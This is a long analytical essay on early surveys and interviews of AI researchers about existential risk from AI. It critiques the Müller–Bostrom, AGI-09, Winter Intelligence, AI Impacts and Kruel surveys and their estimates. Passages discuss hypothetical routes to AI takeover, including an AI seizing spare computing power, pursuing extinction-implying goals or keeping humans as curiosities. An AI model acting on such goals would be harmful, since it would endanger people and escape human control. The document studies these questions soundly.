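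The same writer had been using "~10% or 5-19%" in conversations about the long-term future, and admitted that the best support for it was an informal survey from a conference ten years earlier. Gregory Lewis, who worked at FHI, replied that he knew of no other sources. Another reader, an effective altruist for four years, was "thoroughly shocked" that knowledgeable people put the risk so high, and thought every other cause must matter far less by comparison.

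Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still cited the 19% figure in October 2021. Its editors kept the word "informal" and the warning to take the results with a grain of salt, but they called the respondents experts.

People have also compared the survey's 5% for AI with later estimates of broader risks. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* noted that the 2008 question covered only extinction caused by superintelligent AI before 2100. Given what researchers in the field worried about around 2008, the commenter thought it unlikely that the respondents would have put the total existential risk from AI at more than four times their answer.

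The *Database of existential risk estimates* says that most of its readers had probably already seen the survey's figures. Its author, who believed the figures had influenced their own choice of career, had come across them many times but had never seen most of the other estimates that Beard and colleagues had collected.

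## Surveys of people at AI conferences, 2009 to 2013

The 2008 Oxford poll was taken at a conference where only one lecture was mainly about AI. Three surveys over the next five years went mostly to people who built AI systems or studied them for a living. Respondents judged how things would turn out if someone built a machine with roughly human abilities, rather than how likely AI was to destroy humanity by some date.

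As early as 1972, Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 computer scientists in Britain and the United States to rate the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes his short account of the results. About half of those who answered called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming". Michie reported these ratings without percentages, so nobody can tell whether "substantial" meant 5% or 50%.

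### AGI-09

The small conference series on general intelligence met in Washington in March 2009. Ben Goertzel, who had helped to found the series, surveyed 21 participants with his father Ted, a sociologist, and Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) gave the highlights in a magazine, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported the survey in a journal. Eleven participants worked or studied at universities, six of them as doctoral students. Most of the others were leaders or researchers at companies and independent organisations, but there was also a patent attorney and an administrator at a non-profit. All but four said they were actively doing AI research.

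For the survey's question about danger, participants estimated the probability of a "negative-to-humanity" outcome if the first AGI to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military, or a private company seeking profit. A machine passes the test if it can hold a conversation well enough to seem human.

Four people put the chance above 60% whoever built the machine. Only four gave the same figure for all three builders, so the other 17 thought the danger depended at least partly on who built it first. Some of the experts worried more about the AGI itself, and others about the people who would control it. Someone who fears misuse has more reason to give the army and a volunteer project different figures than someone who fears the machine's own goals, unless the latter expects one builder to be more careful than another.

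Baum and his co-authors plotted each participant's three answers separately and concluded that the experts lacked consensus. According to *AGI-09 Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects forecasts about AI, they kept the participants in the same order as in their chart of predicted dates. Readers can compare the two charts to see whether the people who expected AGI soonest were also the most worried, although 21 people are too few to establish a pattern.

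The four highest answers are not estimates of existential risk, because the question did not specify how bad a "negative" outcome had to be. AI Impacts describes the question as asking about a "strongly negative" outcome, but that could still include disasters far short of extinction. One participant predicted that AGI would probably eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs, and someone who considered that strongly negative could have answered 70% without expecting anyone to die.

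Participants also disagreed about what passing the Turing test would require. Some asked which version the survey meant, and the surveyors told them to imagine a one-hour conversation, since a chatbot might use tricks to pass a five-minute one. Others argued that the test was harder than doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities and fake human quirks. On that view, the first machine to pass would already surpass humans in important ways, so participants who pictured only a machine that could converse fluently were judging a much weaker one.

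The median participant gave a 10% chance that a machine would pass by 2020, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts considers people who attend such conferences experts, but suspects they are unusually optimistic about how soon human-level AI will come.

### The Winter Intelligence conference

FHI held a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports 35 forms collected there and an estimated response rate of about 41%, which implies an audience of roughly 85. Eight respondents worked in AI and robotics, eight in other kinds of computer science and engineering, and six in philosophy. The rest came from business and various academic subjects, including literature.

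The form defined human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could "substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. Respondents were asked by what year HLMI would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of existing, assuming that no global catastrophe halted progress.

| Chance that HLMI exists | Earliest answer | Middle half of answers | Median | Latest answer |
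|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2015 | 2020–2030 | 2028 | 2080 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2040–2080 | 2050 | 3050 |
| 90% | 2050 | 2100–2250 | 2150 | 10,000 |

The table leaves out anyone who answered "never". Two people implied that HLMI was impossible, and three others implied that the chance of it ever existing was between 50% and 90%.

Respondents then divided their probability among five possible results of creating HLMI, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad/existential catastrophe". Most of the probability went to the two ends of the scale. Sandberg and Bostrom found that many individual respondents put a lot of weight on both extremes, so the pattern did not just reflect a split between hopeful and fearful people.

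A respondent who expected an extreme outcome might give 40% to extremely good, 35% to extremely bad and 25% to everything in between. If a survey had asked for a single score from one to five, this person's average would have been near the middle, like that of someone who expected AI to change very little. The pattern fits the intelligence explosion argument, since a machine with enormous power would probably either do a great deal of good or cause a catastrophe. People who gave later dates for a 10% chance of HLMI also tended to give more weight to neutral consequences, with a correlation of 0.8, which is strong for so few forms.

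Only the survey's question about IBM's Watson computer was answered within weeks. IBM had built Watson to play *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show full of puns and general knowledge, and it was due to face two champions that February. The median respondent gave Watson a 64.5% chance of winning, with answers ranging from 30% to 90%, and it won.

The result is weak evidence about the group's skill. Someone who answered 90% gave the actual outcome three times the probability that someone who answered 30% did, and a single lucky guess could produce that ratio. The forecast also concerned a finished machine that would play a known game a month later. Respondents from AI and computer science were not significantly more confident than the others. Philosophers had the lowest median, 50%, but the groups were so small that this could easily be chance.

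Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the respondents were self-selected and that some had come in groups whose members probably shared views.

### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

The largest of the three surveys was the work of Bostrom and Vincent Müller, a philosopher who organised conferences on the theory of AI. In 2012 and 2013 they sent an online questionnaire to about 550 people in four groups:

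- **PT-AI** was the audience of Müller's 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI. Few of its members did technical work, and many doubted claims that progress in AI would be easy.
- **AGI** consisted of people who had just attended two linked conferences in Oxford, one on building AGI and the other on its impacts and risks.
- **EETN** is the Greek association for AI, whose members are published researchers.
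- **TOP100** was a list of the hundred most cited living AI authors, according to Microsoft's academic search engine.

The survey defined HLMI as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than "virtually all cognitive tasks" in the 2011 survey. Müller and Bostrom had chosen a new term because they thought "human-level intelligence" or "singularity" would put some researchers off. They partly undermined this effort by saying in the invitation that Bostrom would use the answers in a book called *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

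To measure danger, they told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and asked how good or bad its "overall impact on humanity, in the long run" would be. Respondents split 100% probability among five options, the worst of which was "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The last two columns of the table show the mean probability each group gave to the best and worst options.

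| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance of HLMI | Extremely good | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 17% | 18% |
| AGI | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 28% | 24% |
| EETN | 26 of 250 (10%) | 2050 | 31% | 6% |
| TOP100 | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 20% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 24% | 18% |

The average respondent gave another 13% to "on balance bad", bringing the bad outcomes to 31%. The two good options together got 52%, so the average respondent was more hopeful than the 18% suggests on its own.

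Müller and Bostrom described theoretical people as more worried than technical people, but by their own account most of the AGI group, one of the more worried groups, did technical work. Differences in expected dates don't explain the gap either, because the PT-AI and TOP100 groups expected HLMI at almost the same time, yet the PT-AI group's mean estimate of the chance of catastrophe was more than twice as high. The PT-AI and AGI groups, the two that worried more, had both attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised, and the AGI group answered about ten days after a meeting partly about the risks of AGI. People in these groups may have known the arguments better, or been the sort of people whom such arguments attract.

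The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of groups. The AGI group was the most worried, and it made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies. If the people in each group who didn't reply had the same views as those who did, the mean for everyone invited would be about 12% rather than 18%. The mean for just the Greek researchers and the most cited authors is 7%. The four groups aren't a sample of any larger population, so none of these figures represents the opinion of AI experts in general.

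The worst option was also ambiguous, because it joined "extremely bad" to "existential catastrophe" without defining either. Someone who feared a war with a billion deaths and an eventual recovery had no obvious option to choose. In their summary, Müller and Bostrom applied the 31% to the development of superintelligence, but they had asked about HLMI. On average, respondents gave only a 62% chance that superintelligence would arrive within thirty years of HLMI, so many of their answers must have covered both futures with superintelligence and futures without it.

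### "One in five experts"

Press reports took the 18% to mean that one in five experts believed AI would cause an existential catastrophe. This confuses an average probability with a share of people. The mean would be 18% if all 170 respondents had answered 18%, though none of them would have predicted a catastrophe. The press version would be about right only if 31 had answered 100% and the other 139 had answered zero, which also gives a mean of 18%.

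The mean limits how many respondents can have thought catastrophe more likely than not. If 36% had answered 50% and everyone else had answered zero, the mean would be exactly 18%, so fewer than 36% can have answered above 50%. The true share could be anything below that, including zero. The AGI-09 survey does give a share of people, as four of the 21 participants (19%) thought a bad outcome likely whoever built the machine. But they were judging "negative" outcomes rather than catastrophe, so their answers don't support the headline.

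A mean may also be far from what a typical respondent thinks. The mean of 8% among the most cited authors could have come from 29 people who all answered close to 8%, or from two who were certain of disaster and 27 who gave it a 1% chance. Müller and Bostrom reported medians for dates but means for outcomes, perhaps because the means of the five options add up to 100% and the medians need not.

The 18% figure assumes that HLMI exists, so it is not the overall probability that AI will destroy humanity. This condition matters little in the long run, because most respondents expected HLMI eventually. Only seven of the 170 said it would never have a 50% chance of existing. The condition matters more for a forecast with a deadline. A respondent who answered 18% and gave HLMI a 50% chance of existing by 2040 could consistently give at most a 9% chance of catastrophe from it by that year.

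The 18% is more than three times the 2008 poll's median of 5%, but the difference doesn't show that AI specialists were more worried than generalists, or that worry had grown. The 2008 figure was unconditional and covered only extinction before 2100, both of which would make it lower. Reporting a median would also lower it if a few people gave very high estimates.

### How the three surveys compare

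| | AGI-09 | Winter Intelligence | Müller and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 21 | 35 | 170 |
| Response rate | Unknown | About 41% | 31% |
| What the machine can do | Pass the Turing test | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Most human professions |
| Worst outcome offered | Negative to humanity | Extremely bad/existential catastrophe | Extremely bad (existential catastrophe) |
| Result | 4 of 21 above 60% for every builder | Much weight on both extremes | Mean of 18% |
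| Median year for a 50% chance | 2040 | 2050 | 2040 |

The dates are less similar than they look, because each survey described a different machine. Respondents in 2011 gave a later date than those in 2012 and 2013, but they were predicting a more capable machine, so the gap is poor evidence that people had become more optimistic about progress. The surveys differ more in the median year for a 90% chance, which was 2075 at AGI-09 and 2150 at the Winter Intelligence conference. Respondents at the latter evidently thought obstacles were more likely.

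The three surveys are also not independent. FHI ran the 2011 survey and hosted the AGI conference that supplied the largest group of respondents in Müller and Bostrom's survey. That conference was in the same series as AGI-09. Müller and Bostrom noted a significant overlap between the people at AGI-09 and those at the 2011 meeting, and they thanked Sandberg for help wording their questions. Some people probably answered two of the surveys, and perhaps all three.

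### The people who did not answer

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s, had given a keynote lecture at the Thessaloniki conference. He refused to take part in the survey and called even formulating such a questionnaire "biased" and "a waste of time". If sceptics like him didn't respond, the predicted dates would be too early and the estimates of danger probably too high.

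To test for non-response bias, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email. The three who answered all expected HLMI sooner than their group's mean, so Müller and Bostrom found no sign that non-respondents expected it later. They acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. The comparison also covered only dates, not danger, and the 25 people who did not answer the personal email are the ones most likely to share Dreyfus's opinion.

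A 2006 poll may suggest how a less self-selected group would have answered. At a meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, organisers polled prominent researchers and graduate students on the spot, using wireless voting devices. Asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and 41% chose "never". Simulating every aspect of intelligence is a stricter test than being able to do most human professions, which explains some of the difference from the later surveys. Self-selection may explain some of it too, since people need much less interest in the subject to vote during a meeting than to answer an emailed survey.

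Some sceptics did respond. Müller and Bostrom invited comments, and in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments* the computer scientist Stephen Muggleton wrote that book and film sales were largely driving the fear of AI. He thought humanity's other long-term problems needed all the intelligence people could engineer. His comments suggest that he would give catastrophe a low probability.

Self-selection can greatly affect the answers to questions like these. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend an event on the subject at Harvard were surveyed before it began, and gave a mean probability of 50.5% to human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. AI researchers who answered an almost identical question in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2%. Two years of progress in AI and a small change in the wording may explain part of the difference,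 but probably not most of it.

### Whether AI experts predict AI well

Even a perfect sample of experts would help with forecasting only if experts could predict AI accurately. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested whether they could predict its timing. Researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 said when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, usually the one with a 50% probability or the middle of a range, and labelled 62 as expert predictions and 33 as non-expert.

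The experts' predictions often differed by fifty years, so most of them must be wrong by decades. They were also similar to the predictions of non-experts. About 34% of expert predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years away, compared with 39% of non-expert predictions. Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular theory that experts predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them. They found little support for it, as only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's life expectancy.

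Fifteen predictions had already failed, and their waiting times were spread much like those of the rest. Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictors might be making the same mistakes. This similarity is weaker evidence than the disagreement among experts, because a prediction made in 1960 could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a date within about fifty years. Failed predictions therefore tend to have short waiting times even if the people who made them reasoned well.

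Research on expertise suggests why predicting human-level AI is so hard. Experts do best on problems that recur, that they can break into parts, and that give them quick feedback. A doctor who misjudges a dose may find out within hours, but a researcher who predicts human-level AI in 2045 has never seen such a machine and will not find out for decades whether the prediction was right. People can also estimate how long a task will take more easily if it needs only money and steady work than if it needs new ideas. Mathematicians, for example, seldom try to say when someone will prove a famous conjecture. Armstrong and Sotala complained that many predictors treated AI as a matter of steady work without showing that it needed no new ideas.

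Their study did not examine estimates of danger, but the same handicaps apply to them, and some are worse. A predicted date is clearly wrong once the year passes without the event. Almost no outcome would refute an 18% chance of catastrophe, since a good outcome from HLMI was the most likely one under the same forecast. The relevant expertise is also harder to identify. HLMI's long-run effect on humanity depends partly on politics, economics and the goals that builders give their machines, and someone can write good vision software without knowing much about these. The respondents seem to have recognized this. On a scale from 0 to 9, they rated their expertise at 6.26 on average in technical AI and 5.85 in the survey's own questions.

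Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to produce well-founded predictions. Their survey did this better than earlier ones. It showed that some of the most cited people in AI gave catastrophe a probability above zero, which is evidence against the view that the worry came from ignorance of the field.

### Later and larger surveys

AI Impacts has since surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, instead of the audience of a single meeting. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), it contacted 1,634 researchers in 2016 and 352 responded. The survey used a stricter definition of HLMI, which required unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in that survey and by 2059 in the next, reported in *What do ML researchers think about AI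 in 2022?* (Grace, 2022). The date moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). It was 2042 in a fourth survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The 2023 and 2024 surveys asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", without telling people to assume that HLMI would exist. The mean estimate rose from 16.2% to 18.3%, almost exactly Müller and Bostrom's figure, but the median was only 5% in 2023 and 10% in 2024, because a minority with high estimates raised the mean. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, whose median had led to headlines saying that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping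 out humanity. In the fourth survey, 51% of respondents gave such an outcome a chance of at least 10%. But the response rate has fallen with each survey, from 21% in 2016 to 17%, 15% and then 10%. Portfolio adds that the survey probably under-represents people at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the conferences from which AI Impacts draws its names.

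## Alexander Kruel's interviews with AI researchers, 2011 to 2013

From 2011, the blogger Alexander Kruel emailed AI researchers and published their replies. He collected both numerical estimates and the reasons behind them, whereas Müller and Bostrom's survey produced many estimates but few reasons. The Global Challenges Foundation used Kruel's 2013 blog post for its estimate of the risk from AI. Most of the researchers thought AI was very unlikely to cause human extinction, but their reasons differed and sometimes contradicted one another.

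### Who Kruel was and whom he asked

Kruel wrote on LessWrong under the name XiXiDu. *Experts' Answers to Kruel's Questions on the Risks of AI*, a notice from the Icelandic AI institute IIIM, describes him as a self-proclaimed sceptic and transhumanist (someone who favours using technology to enhance humans). He told the researchers that he was not a journalist and had no academic position. He also asked John Baez, a mathematician who had interviewed Yudkowsky, to write a blog post explaining whether Baez rejected Yudkowsky's arguments, did not understand them, or accepted them and would start working to reduce the risk. Kruel felt he lacked the education to write such a critique himself.

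Kruel's stated aim was to "raise and estimate" academic awareness of the danger, but a letter meant to raise concern may not be the best way to measure it. He hoped that researchers who had at least heard of the risk would think twice if they noticed something dramatic. One professor told him he would now take up the subject.

Kruel said he was writing to every computer scientist and AI researcher, "many hundreds" of them, but he also chose some people individually. He wrote first to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, who never replied. He crossed Bill Hibbard off his list after finding that Hibbard had already debated Yudkowsky in public. A LessWrong contributor remarked that he was afraid of Shane Legg and Abram Demski because they did excellent technical work and seemed undeterred by the danger. Kruel asked him for more such names and interviewed Demski because of the remark. The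 series also included people from outside AI, such as the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the statistician Larry Wasserman.

### How the question changed

Kruel asked about the danger in three main forms.

| Version | Outcome | Condition | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to Legg | "Negative" (extinction) or "extremely negative" (suffering) consequences | Badly done AI | None |
| Sent to Hayes, Nilsson and others | Human extinction | Badly done AI | None |
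| Final version | Human extinction | AI that can modify itself and is not provably non-dangerous | 100 years |

In the second version, Kruel asked for the probability of "human extinction as a result of badly done AI". He defined "badly done" as "AGI capable of self-modification that is not provably non-dangerous".

Kruel rewrote his description of human-level AI because LessWrong readers thought researchers were picturing a humanlike robot from science fiction. The final wording in *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* describes an AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming.

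The questions caused a small dispute on LessWrong's wiki. The revision history of LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* shows that someone inserted the words "unreflective, poorly thought-out" and complained that Kruel had taken no care to avoid questions that would provoke disdain. A later edit removed the words. Kruel replied in LessWrong's *Talk:Interview series on risks from AI* that he had twice asked the community to improve the questions and had changed them both times. Despite this consultation, the condition in his question about extinction still caused trouble.

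Kruel defined "badly done" AI more broadly than the ordinary meaning of AI that goes wrong. His definition included even a carefully built machine that worked perfectly, if nobody could prove that it was safe. Demski pointed out that self-modifying programs already existed and had done little harm, so he assumed that Kruel meant only those with roughly human-level abilities. He also observed that the phrase made it hard to give a probability, since an AI with no bad consequences would hardly count as badly done. Another researcher, whom Kruel did not name, thought the idea of a "provably friendly" system was meaningless.

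Kruel's main question also differed from the formula underneath it. The formula gave the chance of extinction if badly done AI exists, but a reader could take the main question to mean the chance that such AI is built and then kills everyone. A person with the same beliefs can give very different answers to the two, as in the earlier example of Anna.

Some of the low answers seem to be unconditional, meaning that they don't assume AGI is built. Paul Cohen wrote that the chance was near zero "from where I sit today", and another researcher did not expect machines in his lifetime to match humans' ability to hasten their own extinction. Doubts about whether AGI would come soon are a good reason for a low unconditional estimate, but they should not affect a conditional one unless the question has a deadline.

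### The answers

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and reports that most of them appeared to find extinction through human-level AI implausible. It gives no median for extinction and calls its own selection of answers arbitrary. Some respondents gave a number:

- Pat Hayes, a veteran researcher on how machines represent knowledge, answered "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous."
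- Nils Nilsson of Stanford, one of the founders of AI research, gave 0.01% for the current century and declined to guess beyond it.
- Tim Finin, a professor at the University of Maryland, wrote 0.001, which is 0.1%.
- Brandon Rohrer of Sandia National Laboratories said less than 1%, but called his answers "wild-ass guesses".
- Peter Gacs, a computer scientist, said near 1%.

Others objected to the question or answered a different one. Pei Wang, an AGI researcher, thought it made little sense to speak of a probability here unless the word lost all its mathematical meaning. But in *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, a separate exchange with the head of the Singularity Institute, he called AGI safety an important issue that people knew too little about to reach any sure conclusion.

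Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance, and thought they would escape extinction only if their "robot masters" decided to keep some of them. If the robots kept a few thousand people as curiosities, that would not count as extinction under Kruel's question, but it might still be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition.

Legg gave the best-known answer, and the highest of those that included a figure. He had recently co-founded DeepMind, had written his doctoral thesis on superintelligent machines, and had won a C$10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute. He said the probability depended heavily on definitions. He expected humans to die out eventually, probably with technology playing a part, but distinguished extinction within a million years from extinction within a year of something like human-level AI. For the latter, he wrote: "I don't know. Maybe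 5%, maybe 50%." He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

Legg gave that range more to admit ignorance than to make a forecast, and reporting only its upper end would misrepresent him. He gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028 and a 90% chance by 2050, but the question about risk assumed badly done AI, and he did not say how likely it was that the first such machine would be badly done. His range therefore can't be turned into an unconditional estimate. He called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered disease a close second. He thought prolonged suffering unlikely, because he expected that a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of humans would do so efficiently.

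### Why the low answers were low

An expert might think extinction unlikely because human-level AI is far away, because such an AI could not rapidly improve itself, or because its goals would not be dangerous. Kruel asked about all three, and a few people gave answers that can be compared. The third column shows the probability each person gave that a human-level AI would become massively superhuman within five years.

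| Respondent | Even chance of human-level AI | Superhuman within five years | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hayes | Rejected the question | Zero | Zero |
| Nilsson | 2050 | 90% | 0.01% this century |
| Finin | In 100 years | 1% | 0.1% |
| Rohrer | 2052 | Less than 1% | Less than 1% |
| Demski | 2027 | Near zero, or 90% with extra computing power | 0.1% |
| Legg | 2028 | No figure | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" |

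Doubt about human-level AI explains little about the interviewees' estimates of extinction risk. Demski expected human-level AI slightly sooner than Legg did, but gave a far lower chance of extinction. The twenty interviewees who gave a full set of dates were not especially cautious about when it would arrive. AI Impacts reports their median dates as 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for a 50% chance and 2070 for a 90% chance.

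Three respondents gave reasons to doubt that an AI could greatly improve itself. Hayes wrote that people who learn something become better informed but not more intelligent, and that the same is true of machines. An anonymous respondent observed that many humans had worked on AI for a long time without producing a single human-level intelligence, and saw no reason why a human-level AI should do much better. Demski thought that a machine would keep gaining knowledge but run short of processing power, so his answer depended on whether it could get more computers.

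Nilsson is the clearest exception, because he thought rapid self-improvement very likely but extinction extremely unlikely. Finin also gave a low figure for extinction, 0.1%. If all of that risk came from the 1% of cases in which a machine rapidly became superhuman, his estimates imply a 10% chance that such a machine would kill everyone. Nilsson gave human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100 and rapid improvement a 90% chance after that. On the same assumption, his 0.01% figure for extinction implies a chance of about 0.012%, roughly 800 times lower than Finin's.

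Nilsson may have been thinking of a less dangerous kind of machine. He replaced human-level intelligence with an "employment test", under which a machine must do about 80% of human jobs as well as people do, and he used the same test for superhuman intelligence. One LessWrong reader thought this made his low estimate more reasonable, since a program that fills orders for paperclips does not have the goal of maximising the number of paperclips in the world. Despite his low estimate, Nilsson thought work on safety should begin at once and grow as AGI came closer.

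Many respondents also expected the machine's goals to be benign. David Plaisted expected people to be worried enough to take precautions, and Kevin Korb thought there was a very good chance of building an AI that behaved reasonably towards humans. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, thought truly intelligent computers would be very friendly. He argued that it would be stupid for them to get in the way of a species as murderous as humans, though his argument works only while the machines are weaker than people.

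Hayes argued that a machine need not have any emotional attitude to humans. He imagined an "unworldly boffin" that answers questions and has no ambition to change the world. LessWrong readers replied that indifferent machines were the kind they worried about, as in Bostrom's example of the giant calculator. Hayes did not address this argument.

One reader partly defended him, using the example of an intelligent street lamp to show that a machine with a narrow goal need not be dangerous if its designers get the limits right. The designers reward the lamp for keeping the light within a broad band, subtract a penalty for the resources it uses, and stop counting after five years. The lamp would have no reason to conquer the world, because the penalty for doing so would exceed the reward for the extra light. Other readers objected that it might build a copy of itself without the penalty. The defender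 admitted that "resources directed towards this goal" is hard to define for a machine, but suspected that anyone able to build an AI that could plan so well would already have solved that problem.

Steve Rayhawk, who helped make The Uncertain Future, suspected that some experts were unworried because they did not know the mathematical theory of ideal AI. The best-known example is AIXI, a model of a perfectly rational learner that would need unlimited computing power. At Rayhawk's suggestion, Kruel added a question about the theory. Hayes replied that he knew it and did not consider it directly relevant to actual work on AI, so ignorance of the theory can't explain his estimate of zero, though it may explain other experts' answers. Legg, who had helped develop the theory, was the most worried of those who gave a number.

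### Demski's chain of probabilities

Demski, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, was the only one of these respondents to show how he calculated his estimate. He listed five conditions under which he thought a human-level AI would be quite likely to cause extinction, and gave each a rough probability.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| The AI is autonomous: it has long-term goals or forms them | 0.1 |
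| Nobody has socialised it | 0.1 |
| It works out how to use spare computing power on the internet | 0.9 |
| It has a goal that implies human extinction | 0.5 |
| It is alone, with no other AI of similar ability | 0.1 |

In the version he first sent, Demski multiplied 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 and got 0.000045, or 0.0045%. He had only five conditions, and a LessWrong reader noticed that an extra 0.1 had slipped in after the 0.9. Without it the product is ten times higher, at 0.00045, or 0.045%. Demski rounded this up to 0.1% to allow for other ways things might go wrong.

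Multiplying the five numbers is valid if each is the probability of its condition given that all the earlier ones hold. The product is then the probability that all five conditions hold. To get the probability of extinction, Demski also needed to multiply by the probability that extinction follows from them, which he left out. Including it would have lowered his result slightly, since he called extinction in such a case likely but not certain.

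He described his multiplication as naive, and the conditions do seem connected. He thought that people's disapproval would tend to correct an AI that behaved badly, so an unsocialised AI is more likely to keep a dangerous goal. If builders who make an autonomous AI fail to socialise it half the time, and an unsocialised one has a fatal goal 80% of the time, the product is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.36%, eight times the corrected figure.

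A chain also gives the probability of only one route to disaster. If the routes don't overlap, the total risk is the sum of their probabilities, so leaving any out makes the estimate too low. Demski mentioned one such route himself, writing that if the AI does have peers, the question becomes whether most of them have goals that are bad for humans. By his own numbers, the chance of peers is 0.9. If the chance that most of them have bad goals is 0.1, this route adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.081%. That is higher than the probability of the original route and more than he allowed for everything he had left out. J. Storrs Hall, another interviewee, described a further route that would not require the AI to be unsocialised or alone, in which an army puts an AI in charge of a doomsday weapon and another army calls its bluff.

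Long chains of conditions also tend to produce small probabilities, because each added condition lowers the product. Ten conditions with an 80% chance each have a combined probability of only 11%. Demski admitted that he had listed things that might reduce the risk and multiplied their probabilities, and he wondered whether he had found so many only because he was looking for them.

Some years before the interview, Yudkowsky had asked Demski by phone whether he would publish the correct logic for AI if he found it. Demski said yes, and Yudkowsky decided that working with him was too risky. Demski then estimated the risk to check whether he was being rational, and concluded that he should carry on, but just barely. His estimate for Kruel was much lower, although he had tried harder the first time to show that AI was safe. He thought he had started his first estimate from Yudkowsky's high one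 and had not moved far enough from it.

### What LessWrong readers answered

In a LessWrong post, *Survey*, Kruel asked the site's readers questions similar to those he was asking the experts, because he thought it only fair. He asked people not to downvote comments for simply answering. The key question was about a "negative/extremely negative Singularity" resulting from badly done AI.

The answers ranged from zero to about 100%. One respondent thought human-level AI was impossible and answered zero. Another answered about 100%, but was assuming that the AI was bad and warned that the figure was not a real probability. The other answers were "very, very close to zero", under 5%, 40%, at least 50%, and 99% for an AI that was "good, but not good enough".

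Much of this spread came from the ambiguity of the question. One reader asked which event the probability referred to and what it was conditional on, and listed several readings that would have "strongly different answers". Another gave a 10% chance that badly done AGI would be built and lead to disaster, but a 30% to 97% chance of disaster if it were built. Those figures imply a chance of about 10% to 33% that badly done AGI would be built.

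Kruel clarified his wording to define "negative" as human extinction and "extremely negative" as human suffering, the definitions he also used with Legg. Readers still disagreed about which was more likely. One gave 10% for extinction and 0.5% for suffering, reasoning that people would probably just die. Another gave 8% for extinction and 16% for suffering.

### What the interviews can support

The interviews are much better evidence of how researchers reasoned than of how many held each view. Kruel spoke of contacting many more than 300 people, and even 300 would make 37 interviews a response rate of only about 12%. He printed brief replies from eleven people who declined to answer or did not want their answers published. One was "a roboticist and not a futurist", another's employer did not allow it, and a third thought the subject was best left to science fiction writers. People like the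 third would probably have given low estimates of the risk, so their absence may make the interviewees look more worried than researchers in general.

The interviewees did not answer independently. Kruel's letter listed the people he had already interviewed, Rohrer had enjoyed reading earlier replies, and Bentley said he agreed with Hayes. They also knew that LessWrong readers would discuss what they wrote, sometimes rudely. One reader called Hayes the "most clueless of the bunch". Kruel reported that one researcher, after seeing the comments, was thinking of not posting anything. Another reader warned that the questions could make researchers less willing to listen to serious arguments about AI risk.

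The wording may have pushed some answers upwards. When Kruel asked how much money the problem needed, he offered three options for an increase ("little more", "much more" and "vastly more"), one for no change ("no more") and only one for a cut ("less").

Readers disagreed about what to conclude from the experts' lack of concern. One lowered his estimate of the danger after reading Hayes, because someone who knew the field well thought the danger was nonsense. Another argued that the danger was greater if the people building AI denied it, because they would be less likely to take precautions. The same reply can reasonably have both effects, and which one is stronger depends on how much the researchers knew about general intelligence and how likely they were to build it. The second reader thought experts on narrow AI had little authority on either point, so he changed his estimate only slightly.

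## What LessWrong readers feared most, 2009 to 2014

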